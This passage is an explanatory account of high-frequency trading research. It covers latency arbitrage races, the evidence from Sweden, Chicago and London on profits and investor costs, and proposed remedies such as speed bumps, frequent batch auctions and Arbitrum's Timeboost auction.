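Many of the other firms were not trying to be fastest. The typical firm took about 22 milliseconds to react, more than 300 times as long as the leader took in 2010. One or two of the 16 took half a second, longer than the people in Woods's experiment needed to press a button. So a firm can count as an HFT firm, and trade entirely by program, without competing over microseconds.

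### What a place in the ranking was worth

Baron and colleagues compared the firms' revenue with their absolute latency and their speed rank, allowing for differences such as how many shares each firm was willing to hold. The table gives the average revenue their estimates imply, with dollar figures at the end-of-2014 exchange rate.

| Place in the speed ranking | Revenue per day (kronor) | Revenue per day (dollars) |
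|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 51,000 | 6,500 |
| Second to fifth | 26,300 | 3,400 |
| Outside the top five | 10,900 | 1,400 |

The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five, and about twice as much as the four just behind it. Firms with lower absolute latency also earned more, but absolute latency had no statistically reliable effect once the calculation accounted for speed rank.

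This is what Cramton and colleagues' model predicts for firms that compete for the same stale quotes. But in the model a firm that always arrives too late earns nothing, whereas the slower Swedish firms earned $1,400 a day on average, presumably from trades in which a few milliseconds did not matter. About a quarter of the 16 lost money over the period, even before fees.

The sums were also modest. At $6,500 a day, the fastest firm would have made about $1.6 million a year from trading the shares of 25 of the largest companies in Sweden. A firm would probably have to use fast equipment in many countries to recover the cost, and all 16 firms traded internationally.

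The fastest firms traded far more than the others but did not reliably earn more revenue per million kronor traded. Baron and colleagues conclude that the fastest firms reached more opportunities in time but were no better than the rest at interpreting information.

Their data on prices ten seconds after each trade complicate this conclusion. When a top-five firm accepted someone else's offer, the price moved in its favour by 0.65 basis points more than for a slower firm, or 65 cents on a $10,000 trade. When others accepted a top-five firm's offers, it kept about 48 cents more than a slower firm did. Fast firms were therefore better at both sniping and avoiding it over ten seconds, but they did not reliably earn more per krona by the end of the day.

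The ranking depends on timestamps from a data company, which recorded when news of a trade reached its own computers. Baron and colleagues checked the ranking with a measure that doesn't rely on timestamps. Whenever a trade used up all the shares on offer at a price, they noted which firm was first to post a new offer there. Firms that ranked highly on this measure also earned more. When they instead averaged each firm's reactions of under a millisecond, the top five still came out ahead, but the extra reward for being the very fastest was no longer statistically reliable. The evidence that being among the fastest firms was profitable is therefore stronger than the evidence that the fastest firm earned an extra reward.

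### Seven firms change places

A firm with excellent engineers may be both fast and profitable, even if speed contributes little to its profits. To isolate the effect of speed, Baron and colleagues used the faster connections that Stockholm's exchange introduced in March 2011 and September 2012. They compared each firm's results in the month before an upgrade with those in the second month after it, which gave firms time to adapt.

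Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down. Revenue rose in both groups, but more among the firms that moved up. Their trading volume and risk-adjusted returns also rose relative to those of the other group. Revenue per krona traded again showed no reliable difference.

Seven firms is a very small sample, and one firm's unusually good month could change the result. The firms also chose whether to buy the faster connection, a weakness this test shares with Brogaard and colleagues' study of the 2012 upgrade. Baron and colleagues fairly call the evidence suggestive. The result agrees with the five-year comparison but would not be convincing on its own.

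### What the firms kept

The Swedish records show revenue before costs, so Baron and colleagues took costs from the published accounts of five HFT firms that traded in many markets. After trading costs, these firms kept between 27% and 65% of their trading revenue, depending on the firm and year. Virtu, a US firm that was also one of the 16 in Sweden, kept 40% in 2014. It spent about 34% on fees to brokers, exchanges and clearing houses, and about 15% on communications, data processing and equipment.

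In the simplest version of Cramton and colleagues' model, firms spend the whole prize on speed, but the successful firms in these accounts appear to have kept some of it. The accounts don't list pay as a separate cost, however, and Aquilina and colleagues describe skilled staff as perhaps the most important investment in speed, so part of the apparent profit may have gone to engineers. The accounts also combine races with slower kinds of trading. For both reasons, we can't tell from them how much of the prize the firms kept.

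### Established firms and newcomers

In Sweden, revenue and market share hardly spread to more firms in five years, even though profits like these would normally attract competitors. The 16 firms' combined revenue was about 166,000 kronor a day in early 2010 and rose slightly after that. Each firm traded more over time but earned less per krona traded, so its revenue stayed about the same.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. Sixteen equal firms would score about 0.06, and a monopoly would score 1. The index for HFT revenue in Sweden stayed between 0.28 and 0.35, about the score for three equal firms, with no clear trend. The index for trading volume fell very slightly. The revenue index probably overstates concentration, because Baron and colleagues calculated it daily and then averaged it. If a different firm got lucky each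 day, every day would look concentrated even though the firms earned similar amounts over a year.

The same firms tended to stay ahead, so luck alone does not explain their success. A firm whose revenue was well above average in one month typically kept about 63% of that lead the next month. Actively managed mutual funds generally show no such persistence.

HFT firms that were new to a share earned less from it than established firms did. The gap was 1,900 kronor a day in the first month of trading, 3,050 in the second and 780 in the third. Newcomers were also slower, by 23 to 135 milliseconds on average. On any given day in its first month, a newcomer was 1.4 percentage points more likely than an established firm to stop trading the share. Over the 21 or so trading days in a month, that adds up to roughly a one-in-four chance of leaving.

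These figures count a firm as a newcomer to each share it started trading, even if it was a large firm that already traded other Swedish companies. They therefore don't show how a start-up would have done. The gap was also wider in the second month than in the first, which doesn't suggest that newcomers learned steadily from experience. But the newcomers were slower, which fits the idea that established firms stayed ahead by being faster.

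### The same pattern in Chicago

The research began with the E-mini future in Chicago. In an earlier version of the paper, *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014) used trades from August 2010 to August 2012. They identified 85 HFT accounts by their heavy trading and small holdings. As in Sweden, a few firms took much of the revenue, the faster ones earned more, and newcomers earned less and were more likely to leave.

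The two studies produced similar results in very different markets. The E-mini trades only on the CME, while Swedish shares trade on several competing venues. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to something peculiar to Stockholm.

The Chicago study also separated firms that mostly accepted other traders' offers from firms that mostly posted their own. After allowing for general market movements, the accepting firms earned an average of 91% a year and the posting firms 23%, so sniping evidently paid better than making markets. These returns assume that a firm put down the full value of every contract. The exchange required only about a tenth of that, so returns on the money tied up were probably several times higher. The accepting firms made about 45% of their revenue at the expense of other HFT firms.

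Estimates of total profits changed as the research progressed. In August 2012, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko reported in *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (2012) that 31 firms had earned over $29 million from one E-mini contract in a month. By November, Baron and colleagues gave a total of over $23 million for August 2010. Even the lower figure is about four times what the 16 firms in Sweden would have earned from their 25 stocks in a year at their early 2010 rate.

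The cost to other traders was small relative to how much they traded. HFT firms' revenue came to 22 cents for every $10,000 that other traders bought or sold in the E-mini. In Sweden it ranged from 11 to 43 cents, while investors paid roughly $2 to $6 per $10,000 to cross half the bid-ask spread.

Newcomers that earn little can still benefit investors by forcing established firms to quote better prices. According to Baron and colleagues, Brogaard and Garriott studied HFT firms' entry and exit and found that more competition among them improved liquidity, meaning narrower spreads or more shares on offer. Johannes Breckenfelder studied Swedish shares and reached the opposite conclusion. The theory gives one reason both could be right, since a newcomer that posts quotes competes with market makers on price, while one that snipes adds to their losses.

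### Finding a race in 2.2 billion messages

The Swedish and Chicago records show completed trades, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a firm that won a race from one that had no rival. For the London study, Aquilina and colleagues had all of the about 2.2 billion messages that traders and the exchange sent each other about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days, from August to October 2015. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network recorded when each message arrived, before the exchange's own delays could affect the sequence.

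They searched for moments when at least two traders acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book. At least one had to be trying to trade against the quote, and the others could be doing the same or trying to cancel. At least one attempt had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The race for eight dollars would have met these conditions, because F's purchase succeeded, G's order came back unfilled and M's cancellation was too late.

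The messages also had to arrive so close together that the later trader could not have been reacting to the earlier one. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest program then needed at least 29 microseconds to respond. So if a second message arrived within about 180 microseconds of the first, both traders must have been responding to something else, usually the same piece of news. G's order came six microseconds after F's, well inside that limit. The limit varied with how busy the exchange was, but Aquilina and colleagues never allowed more than 500 microseconds.

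Very few of these races could have been coincidences. If messages arrived at random, two traders would act on the same side of a large company's order book within 200 microseconds of each other only once or twice a day. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The average for the next 250 companies was 70.

The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds, and half of the races had a margin of less than 46 microseconds. Races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and races accounted for about 22% of the day's trading in FTSE 100 shares.

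### A few winners, and none that always won

The common description of fast trading as a winner-take-most business fits a single race well but the whole set of races less well. The three most successful firms together won about 55% of races, but they were also the first to lose in about 66%. In FTSE 100 shares, the leading firm won 21% of races and was the first to lose in 18%. The next firm won 18% and was the first to lose in 27%.

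The top six firms won 82% of races, and four more won between 2% and 4% each, so a few firms shared the winnings. If the leader's races were of average value, its share would have been worth about £13 million a year across the UK market, which is a good reward for speed but far short of control of the market.

The leading firms were so close in speed that a shorter cable, a slightly faster program or a random delay could decide a race, which helps explain why they kept beating each other. One firm may also have received news from Chicago sooner, and another news from Frankfurt. Firms outside the group seldom won, although many also traded by program.

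Four of the top six firms were mainly snipers. In races, they took five times as much from others' quotes as others took from theirs. The other two took a lot from others' quotes and also had a lot taken from their own. The table shows who took from whom, as a percentage of all trading in races.

| Who accepted the offer | From the four snipers | From the two mixed firms | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
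| The four snipers | 6% | 17% | 34% |
| The two mixed firms | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Everyone else | 3% | 7% | 10% |

The largest flow, about a third of the total, went from traders outside the top six to the four snipers. Flows among the top six made up nearly another third. "Everyone else" includes banks and slower trading firms as well as investors, so the table does not show how much came directly from people's savings.

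About 90% of races ended with a trade against the stale quote, and in about 10% the quote's owner cancelled it in time. Owners usually did not try to cancel. The top six firms attempted it in about 35% of the races over their quotes, and other firms in fewer than 8%. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time a market maker's program detected that its quote was stale, it had often already received the exchange's message that the quote had been filled.

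### Two pounds at a time

Aquilina and colleagues valued each race by comparing the price the winner paid or received with the middle of the spread ten seconds later. The average gain was a little over half a tick per share, or £2 a race. In FTSE 100 shares, the winner gained about £7 or more in only a tenth of races.

In about one race in five, the winner had lost money a second later because the price had not moved as expected. Unlike the news in the model, real signals are sometimes wrong. The winners' odds were still much better than in most fast trading. Aquilina and colleagues cite Virtu's chief executive as saying that around 51% or 52% of the firm's trades made money.

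With so many trades, a firm needs only a small edge on each to make money almost every day. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, Virtu reported that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days, a period of almost five years. A firm could expect a similar record if it won just 51.5% of its trades, provided it made about 11,000 independent trades a day and gained or lost the same amount on each.

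Real trades vary in size and often go wrong together, so Virtu probably needed more than that. The figure comes from the prospectus, which was meant to sell shares and does not show how much of the money came from speed. But the record is consistent with Virtu losing money on almost half its trades. It is evidence that the firm made very many small bets and controlled risk carefully, but it doesn't show that Virtu was always first.

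### What investors paid

The winners' profits were about £132,000 a day on the London exchange. That was 0.42 basis points of the value of all trading, or 42p on a £10,000 trade. It was 0.53 basis points of the value of trading outside races, where market makers have to recover their losses.

An investor who traded immediately paid about 3.2 basis points, or £3.20 on £10,000, to cross half the spread. The 53p is 17% of that, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would be 17% cheaper without latency arbitrage, and about 20% cheaper for shares in the largest companies.

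The 17% is a calculation, since London never stopped the races. It assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving, as they would in Cramton and colleagues' model. Market makers' results give this some support. Outside races, they kept an average of 23p for every £10,000 traded, after allowing for price moves in the following ten seconds. In races, they lost £1.83 on the same amount. The top six firms lost almost as much as others when their quotes were sniped. Market makers that lose this much on a fifth of their trading have to charge more on the rest, but this does not prove that they would pass on the whole saving if the losses stopped.

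Storms on the route from Chicago provide a rough check on the 17% figure from actual prices. Trading costs fell by up to 5.2% when rain took away the microwave firms' lead. The effect should be smaller than 17%, because firms with fibre links could still race each other in the rain.

The cost in London is higher than the 11 to 43 cents that other traders paid HFT firms in Sweden, even though races are only part of what HFT firms do. The Swedish figure is the firms' revenue after subtracting their losses, including those to each other, while the London figure counts every winner's gain, even when the loser was another HFT firm. The total amount won in races can therefore be larger than the amount HFT firms as a group take from other traders.

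In *Flash Boys* (2014), Michael Lewis called the market rigged, while Bill Harts, the lobbyist who welcomed the rain study, dismissed widespread latency arbitrage as a myth. Aquilina and colleagues partly agree with both. Losing 53p on £10,000 makes little difference to a household saving for retirement, but it matters to a fund that trades billions.

### From nine weeks in London to $5 billion a year

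The results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The next table shows the results for different limits. Its last three columns cover all 350 companies.

| Longest gap allowed | Races per day in a FTSE 100 share | Share of trading in races | Cost on all trading (basis points) | Possible cut in trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
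| 100 microseconds | 389 | 13% | 0.26 | 9% |
| Main method, usually about 200 microseconds | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A short time limit misses firms racing with slower equipment, while a long one may include traders reacting to the winner's trade or to later news. No limit is clearly right, and the choice affects the results far more than statistical error does. Budish, who worked on the London study, had also helped develop the theory and proposed a remedy based on it, which is a reason to consider the whole range of estimates and not just the middle. Even by the lowest estimate, a tenth of trading took place in races.

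The method also misses some races. If a slower firm's program detects that the shares are already gone, it sends no order, and a race with only one message looks like an ordinary trade.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate the annual prize at about £60 million for the whole UK. They applied the London rate to trading on the world's stock exchanges and got $4.8 billion for 2018, which they round to $5 billion. The shortest and longest limits in the table give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic brought exceptionally heavy trading, they estimate $6.5 billion to $7 billion, within a range of $3.1 billion to $11.4 billion.

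These worldwide figures are extrapolated from race data from a single exchange. About 58% of the 2018 estimate comes from the three largest US exchange groups, for which the study has no race data. Races may be more common in the United States than in the UK, because it has more exchanges trading the same shares and more trading in index-tracking funds. The trading data are also flawed, because some exchanges include opening and closing auctions, in which speed matters less, and the totals omit private trading venues where sniping also occurs. The estimate also excludes futures, bonds and currencies. The London study makes Cramton and colleagues' guess of billions of dollars a year much more credible, but it doesn't establish the figure to the nearest billion.

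The figures for later years also cannot show whether racing became more or less profitable after 2015, because they assume that the rate measured that autumn stayed the same. Aquilina and colleagues multiplied that rate by each year's trading, with a small adjustment in some versions for how much prices moved. Measuring a change would require failed messages from later years. They planned to release their code so that others could repeat the count elsewhere, but noted in 2021 that most regulators did not collect such messages and that exchanges did not keep them consistently.

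## Attempts to end the race, 2013 to 2026

In Cramton and colleagues' model, trading firms would be better off if they all stopped buying speed, but no firm can bring that about by stopping alone. Attempts to end the race have therefore come mostly from exchanges and regulators, and in 2025 from a blockchain. The progress of each attempt depended largely on who had to act and what they stood to lose.

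### One firm slows down

A firm that stops paying for speed loses every contested trade. In the example with nine fast firms, it saves about as much money as it gives up in income. But the other eight then each earn 1.14 cents a minute before paying one cent for their equipment. That is enough to attract a new ninth firm, and investors pay as much as before.

A real firm has more to lose if it has already paid for its towers and engineers, or if it earns more than its rivals. It could stay in the market and make money from trades that don't depend on being first, as the slower HFT firms in Sweden apparently did, but that would leave the races to other firms.

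### An exchange makes orders wait

An exchange has more power than any trading firm because it decides when each message takes effect. IEX, which won approval as a US stock exchange in June 2016, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, a delay traders call a speed bump. According to *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025), its main purpose is to stop fast traders from picking off standing orders when prices are moving quickly.

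A delay that applies to everybody does not change who wins a race. In the race for eight dollars, F's order reached the exchange nine microseconds before M's cancellation. If the exchange had held both messages for 350 microseconds, F would still have been nine microseconds ahead.

The delay helps only if some actions are exempt from it. An exchange could, for example, watch prices elsewhere and update a customer's standing order itself while the sniper's order is waiting. A price takes 200 to 300 microseconds to travel between US trading venues, so a 350-microsecond delay is just long enough for the exchange to receive the new price before the sniper's order arrives. The exchange would not update an order with a fixed price, such as the pension fund's offer at $100.02. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) classes IEX's design among those that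 address only part of latency arbitrage.

A more direct remedy is to delay orders that would trade against a standing quote but let cancellations through immediately. A 350-microsecond delay on F's order alone would have let M's cancellation take effect 341 microseconds before F could buy. Toronto's Alpha exchange and Eurex introduced such delays, but the SEC rejected a similar proposal from Cboe's EDGA exchange.

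The Chicago Stock Exchange, which had a very small market share, proposed a one-sided delay in 2017. Budish and colleagues think the proposal would completely solve latency arbitrage, at least in theory. Larger exchanges opposed it. The NYSE's owner then bought the Chicago exchange for $70 million and withdrew the proposal in 2018. The purchase may not have been intended to stop the delay, since many people in the industry thought the exchange's main asset was its licence.

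One-sided delays also have drawbacks. An ordinary investor's order has to wait, and if prices move in the meantime, M can withdraw the offer that the investor was trying to accept. Nasdaq's dealers had a cruder version of this freedom until the SEC made their quotes binding in 1988. The delay also protects only traders who can react before it ends, so it would not help a pension fund that has no fast program.

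Results from a single exchange can also mislead. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay at one exchange concentrates informed trading at the faster one. Spreads at the slower exchange could then narrow partly because informed traders had left. A fair test would have to measure trading costs at both exchanges.

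### Two orders, five microseconds apart

In 2013, Cramton and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, which go further than a delay. The exchange collects orders over a short interval and then matches them together at one price.

Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second. News from Chicago has just raised the fund's value to $100.03, and M and the pension fund are still offering 800 shares between them at $100.02. F's order to buy all 800 arrives, and G's arrives 5 microseconds later. On today's exchanges F gets the shares and the whole $8. In a batch auction the two orders count as simultaneous, and the shares go to whichever firm offers more.

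If the exchange accepts prices in tenths of a cent, F might bid $100.029 and G $100.028. The auction sets a single price at which buyers want exactly as many shares as sellers are offering, and here that price lies between the two bids. F gets all 800 shares but makes at most $1.60, while M and the pension fund keep at least $6.40 of the $8 they would otherwise have lost. M could also avoid the sale, because its cancellation would arrive long before the auction.

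With a one-cent tick, neither firm in this example would bid above $100.02, because buying at $100.03 would leave no profit. The two would tie at the stale price, and whichever firm got the shares would gain at the sellers' expense. Batching therefore shifts competition from speed to price only if prices can move in steps smaller than the profit at stake.

Being faster would still help occasionally. Budish points out that a small lead matters only when news arrives so close to the end of a batch that the faster firm can act on it in time and the slower one can't. With a lead of 5 microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second, that window is 1/20,000 of the interval. Even then, the faster firm would have to outbid any equally fast rival. When the news is a price from the exchange's own previous auction, every firm receives it at the same time and has almost the whole interval to respond.

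Batching would also give firms time to check orders for errors before sending them. With a tenth of a second between auctions, a firm could take thousands of microseconds to run checks without falling behind.

The technology for all of this is already in use. US exchanges open and close the day with auctions, and European venues run periodic auctions in shares. But an exchange that already uses batches may still give them up, as Taiwan's did in 2020 when it moved to continuous trading.

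### Objections to batching

Shares trade on many exchanges, so a single batch exchange would operate alongside continuous ones. In Budish and colleagues' model, investors can freely compare prices on every exchange, so they would all move to the batch exchange to avoid sniping. In practice, brokers choose where to send most orders, and they may have little reason to seek a saving of about 50 cents on $10,000 that goes to the customer. Regulation NMS also protects only quotes that a computer can trade against immediately, so it may not protect quotes on a batch exchange, where orders wait for the next auction.

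Budish and colleagues acknowledge some of these frictions, including the tick, exchanges' fee structures and conflicts between brokers and their customers. The prediction that a batch exchange would win the market rests on a model, and these frictions make it less secure than the finding that races cost investors money, which draws on records of races that economists can count.

Budish lists the best length for the interval as an open research question. A longer interval brings more buyers and sellers together but leaves orders standing while prices change elsewhere. Adadurov and colleagues cite Fricke and Gerig's calculation that the best interval for a typical S&P 500 share is a few seconds. A much shorter interval, a tenth of a second, would still make a lead of microseconds almost worthless and so do much to end the race.

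Adadurov and colleagues also estimated how much a longer wait between price updates disadvantages a market maker. They compared trading pools on Ethereum, a blockchain that processes transactions in blocks about twelve seconds apart, with prices on Binance, a conventional cryptocurrency exchange, from June to August 2026. They calculated the proportion of better-informed traders that a market maker updating its price every twelve seconds would have to turn away to offer as narrow a spread as one updating every second.

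If price changes followed a bell curve, the typical move would grow with the square root of time. A price would move about 3.5 times as far in twelve seconds as in one, and the slower market maker would have to turn away 71.1% of the better-informed traders. In the data, the figure was 84.5%. Prices did not change in 73% of seconds, so updating every second usually leaves nothing to exploit, whereas over twelve seconds the occasional jumps accumulate.

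These losses are probably larger than those a long interval would cause in a batch auction. The pools sell at a price set by a formula, whereas in a batch auction, traders competing for a stale quote would bid up the price its owner receives. The figures are still a good reason to prefer a short interval, at least while other venues trade continuously.

Critics also object that batching would make prices slower to reflect news. An exchange that batched orders every tenth of a second would publish new prices ten times a second. Even under continuous trading, the shares of Home Depot and Lowe's hardly moved together over intervals that short, so batching would delay little information. The objection is stronger against intervals of several seconds, during which someone who wants to trade has to wait without knowing the price.

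### Why the exchanges kept the race

US exchanges earn very little from trading itself. Budish and colleagues used financial filings for 2015 to calculate an average fee of $0.0001 per share on each side of a trade. An exchange therefore earns about one cent when someone buys $10,000 of stock at $100 a share. At London's rate, latency arbitrage adds about 50 cents to the same purchase.

The exchanges make much more from selling speed. In 2015, the three main US exchange groups took in between $675 million and $790 million from colocation, fast connections and direct data feeds for share trading. Nasdaq's income from colocation and connections grew by 16% a year from 2006 to 2017. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three groups' total reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022, assuming it grew by 10% a year after 2015.

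Competition holds down trading fees but not what exchanges charge for faster access. An investor can buy the same share on any exchange, so an exchange that charges more for a trade loses the order. But a trading firm that wants to be first to a stale quote on Nasdaq needs a server next to Nasdaq's, and only Nasdaq can rent out that space.

The exchanges cannot take the whole prize, because trading firms can respond to high charges by posting their quotes elsewhere. If M is the number of exchanges and N the number of fast firms, the model limits the exchanges' combined share of the prize to less than

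M / ((M − 1)(N − 1))

With three exchanges and nine fast firms, the limit is 3/16, or about 19%. In the example with a prize of 9.1 cents a minute, the exchanges could together earn up to 1.7 cents a minute, or nearly 0.6 cents each if they split it equally.

If one of the three exchanges switches to batch auctions, sniping stops there, so its spread can narrow and all the trading moves to it. It can then charge investors almost as much as they save, which is at least 8.1 cents a minute in the model. If a second exchange copies it, the two compete until trading fees reach zero, and nobody needs to pay either of them for speed. The table gives one exchange's income in cents per minute.

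| | The other two keep continuous trading | At least one other exchange uses batches |
|---|---|---|
| This exchange keeps continuous trading | up to 0.6 | 0 |
| This exchange uses batches | at least 8.1 | 0 |

An exchange that considered only the next minute would switch, since it could gain and would never lose. But exchanges expect to be in business for years and know that rivals can copy them, so they have to weigh 8.1 cents a minute from switching, until that happens, against 0.6 cents a minute indefinitely from not switching.

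At an interest rate of 5%, the two are worth about the same if rivals take 18 months to copy the design. If rivals can copy it faster, the exchange is better off not trying to end the race. All three can therefore keep continuous trading without any agreement, because each expects that if it switched to batching, the others would follow and wipe out everyone's income.

This is only one of the model's possible outcomes, but it fits what happened. In 2023, Budish said that the private sector had still not solved the problem. Exchanges were aware of the idea, however. In 2017, the CME applied for a patent on a design that Budish and colleagues describe as essentially a batch auction, although the application avoided the word "auction".

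The model also explains why proposals came from newcomers and small exchanges, which had little income from speed to lose. Newcomers did, however, have startup costs. IEX is estimated to have raised more than $100 million from investors before it won approval.

Large investors could in principle pay for a batch exchange themselves. But the race costs each of them little, even though the total is large, while a few trading firms and exchanges earn enough from it to defend it. Investors therefore find it hard to organise, which is the usual argument for leaving such a problem to a regulator.

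### The SEC invites proposals

The SEC could have ordered exchanges to change, but in 2014 its chair, Mary Jo White, said she was wary of a rule that set the best trading speed. She was open to exchanges adopting frequent batch auctions or similar designs themselves. Her approach relied on exchanges having enough reason to do so, which they lacked if Budish and colleagues are right about their incentives.

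They suggest that the SEC could go beyond permitting batching, without ordering it, by letting the first exchange to introduce it keep the design to itself for a time. US drug regulators similarly give makers of some unpatented medicines a period without competitors. They roughly calculate that one or two years might be enough. The 18 months in the example falls in that range partly by luck, since the example's numbers are invented.

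In October 2019 the SEC invited proposals for new ways to trade shares that seldom change hands, and mentioned batch auctions as a possibility. It indicated that it might stop other exchanges from trading such shares if they were listed on an exchange with a new design. That would have given the innovating exchange the kind of protection that Budish and colleagues had in mind, but only for the shares where sniping is presumably least profitable.

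In February 2020 the SEC cited their work when it proposed changes to the market for exchange data. More competition in data might reduce what exchanges charge for speed, but the matching rules that make speed valuable would stay the same. Trading rules also take a long time to change, as the delay to the half-cent tick shows.

### A blockchain sells the head start

Arbitrum, a blockchain network, found a way to make money by weakening a speed race. It processes transactions itself and later records them in batches on Ethereum. One computer, the sequencer, decides the order of transactions, and until April 2025 it used the order in which they arrived. Much of the competition to arrive first came from traders who saw a price change on an exchange such as Binance and wanted to trade on Arbitrum at the old price.

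These traders could not easily buy a faster connection, because messages reached the sequencer over public networks with random delays. Many sent several copies of the same transaction, hoping one would arrive first. Capponi and Zhu model this as a lottery in which each copy is a ticket. Suppose ten traders compete for an opportunity worth $10 and each copy costs 10 cents. In equilibrium each trader sends nine copies, so together they spend $9 to win $10.

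On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced an auction called Timeboost. Each minute it sells one trader access to an express lane for the next minute and delays everybody else's transactions by 200 milliseconds, roughly a human reaction time. Traders submit sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and the money goes to the organisation that governs Arbitrum.

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four similar networks over the two months before the change and the two months after. They counted a transaction as a repeat if it was identical to another sent within two seconds. Repeats fell on Arbitrum relative to the other networks, and its income from failed repeats and the auction rose. When they compared Arbitrum only with its own past, adjusting for trading volume and fees, repeats fell by roughly 36% to 44%, with a wide margin of error.

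*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025, since updated with data to April 2026), however, concludes that Timeboost does not necessarily reduce spam and has moved some of it into the express lane. About 30% of the 48.5 million express-lane transactions failed. Across the whole network, the failure rate fell only from 13.8% before the auction was introduced to 12.6% afterward.

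The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. The first counts bursts of identical transactions in the early months, and the second counts every failure over a year. The comparison with other networks tests whether traders sent fewer copies at first, and they probably did. But a 200-millisecond lead does not guarantee that the old price will still be available, and whoever has the lane can keep trying.

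Three bidders won 99.74% of the nearly 495,000 auctions, and 29 others won the rest. Two of the three were trading firms, Selini Capital and Wintermute, which together won 77%. The third was Kairos, a service that buys the lane and resells access to it. The typical auction had two bids. Selling the head start openly therefore did not spread it more widely than the speed race in London, where the top six firms won 82% of races.

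Arbitrum collected about $7.1 million in the first year, or roughly $14 a minute. Messias and Ferreira Torres estimate that this was less than half of what the winners made from trading in the express lane. When the winner of an auction pays the second-highest bid and there are only two serious bidders, the seller's income falls sharply if either of them holds back.

*Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi, 2026) describes how Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding or bid much less from 12 February 2026 and began to buy access from Kairos instead. Kairos then won nearly every auction at close to the minimum price. Arbitrum raised the minimum substantially on 18 February, and for a time nobody would pay it. A week later Arbitrum lowered it again.

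The price paid fell from 62.7% of the winning bid in February, before the change, to 14.8% afterwards, while the traders' estimated profits hardly changed. Mamageishvili and colleagues think weaker competition between the same two firms is the more likely explanation, although they do not claim that the firms agreed to compete less. If Kairos had instead helped by passing the lane to whichever trader could use it best at each moment, more traders should have appeared and total profits should have risen.

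The two trading firms pay Kairos privately, so it is not known how they and Kairos divided the savings. The study gives an unflattering account of the auction even though one of its economists works for Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum.

Even when the auction worked well, traders still profited from stale prices, and whoever had posted those prices still lost money. The auction let Arbitrum collect part of the profit and discouraged some of the waste. A stock exchange that auctioned a head start would leave market makers with the same losses and investors with the same wide spreads.

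### Who could change the rules, and why they would

The next table sets out what the main attempts needed and how far they got.

| Attempt | Who had to act | What it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm stops buying speed | the firm | nobody's permission | its rivals win its races |
| IEX's delay | a new exchange and the SEC | over $100 million and SEC approval | approved in 2016, but solves only part of the problem |
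| The Chicago Stock Exchange's one-sided delay | a small exchange and the SEC | approval, against larger exchanges' opposition | withdrawn in 2018 after a takeover |
| Batch auctions in place of continuous trading in US shares | the large exchanges, or the SEC | an order, or protection from copying | no solution from the exchanges by 2023 |
| Arbitrum's auction of a head start | the network | an income from the auction | still running in April 2026, with much lower prices |

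In the cases covered here, unilateral restraint by trading firms achieved nothing, and restraint by a single exchange achieved little. Firms did accept some limits on speed, such as the order checks that the SEC imposed on all brokers after 2010. Those checks threatened nobody's income because they mostly didn't change which firms were fastest or how much they gained from it.

Batch auctions and one-sided delays would have reduced the reward for being fastest. The large exchanges had the technology to introduce them but would have lost income. The SEC had the authority to require them but preferred to wait for exchanges to volunteer. Arbitrum could act by itself because it controlled the order of transactions, and it expected to be paid for changing it. But its control over the rules did not protect its income when its two main customers stopped bidding against each other.

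A microwave company removed one speed advantage when it decided it would earn more by selling Chicago prices to everybody than by serving a few traders. But the company had no reason to make speed itself worthless, and trading firms kept competing over smaller differences in speed.

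## Nanoseconds, falling returns and the move to prediction, 2015 to 2026

By 2018, the fastest firm at Eurex responded to a price in 84 nanoseconds. An ordinary processor cannot react that quickly because it works through a list of instructions and keeps fetching data from memory. Trading firms therefore moved their quickest decisions onto field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure for a single task. According to Global Trading's *The need for speed*, FPGAs are now standard in the industry, and some firms design their own chips to save a few more nanoseconds.

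An FPGA can apply only simple rules. In the race for eight dollars, F's chip might hold a finished order to buy 800 shares at $100.02 and send it if the Chicago future rises by a certain amount. People choose the order and the condition in advance, and the chip only checks whether the condition is met.

### Replying before the message has arrived

The fast connections at Eurex carry ten bits per nanosecond, so a 125-byte message takes 100 nanoseconds to arrive. A firm that reads the whole message before replying is already late. *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), a guide from Eurex's owner, Deutsche Börse, explains how firms avoid this wait through what it calls speculative triggering.

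The first bits of an exchange message show only that a message is coming. Later bits identify the data stream and the type of event, and the quantity and price arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the message starts. The fastest firms begin sending an order when the first bit arrives and keep reading while they send. If the message turns out to be useless, they can still alter the rest of the order so that it never trades.

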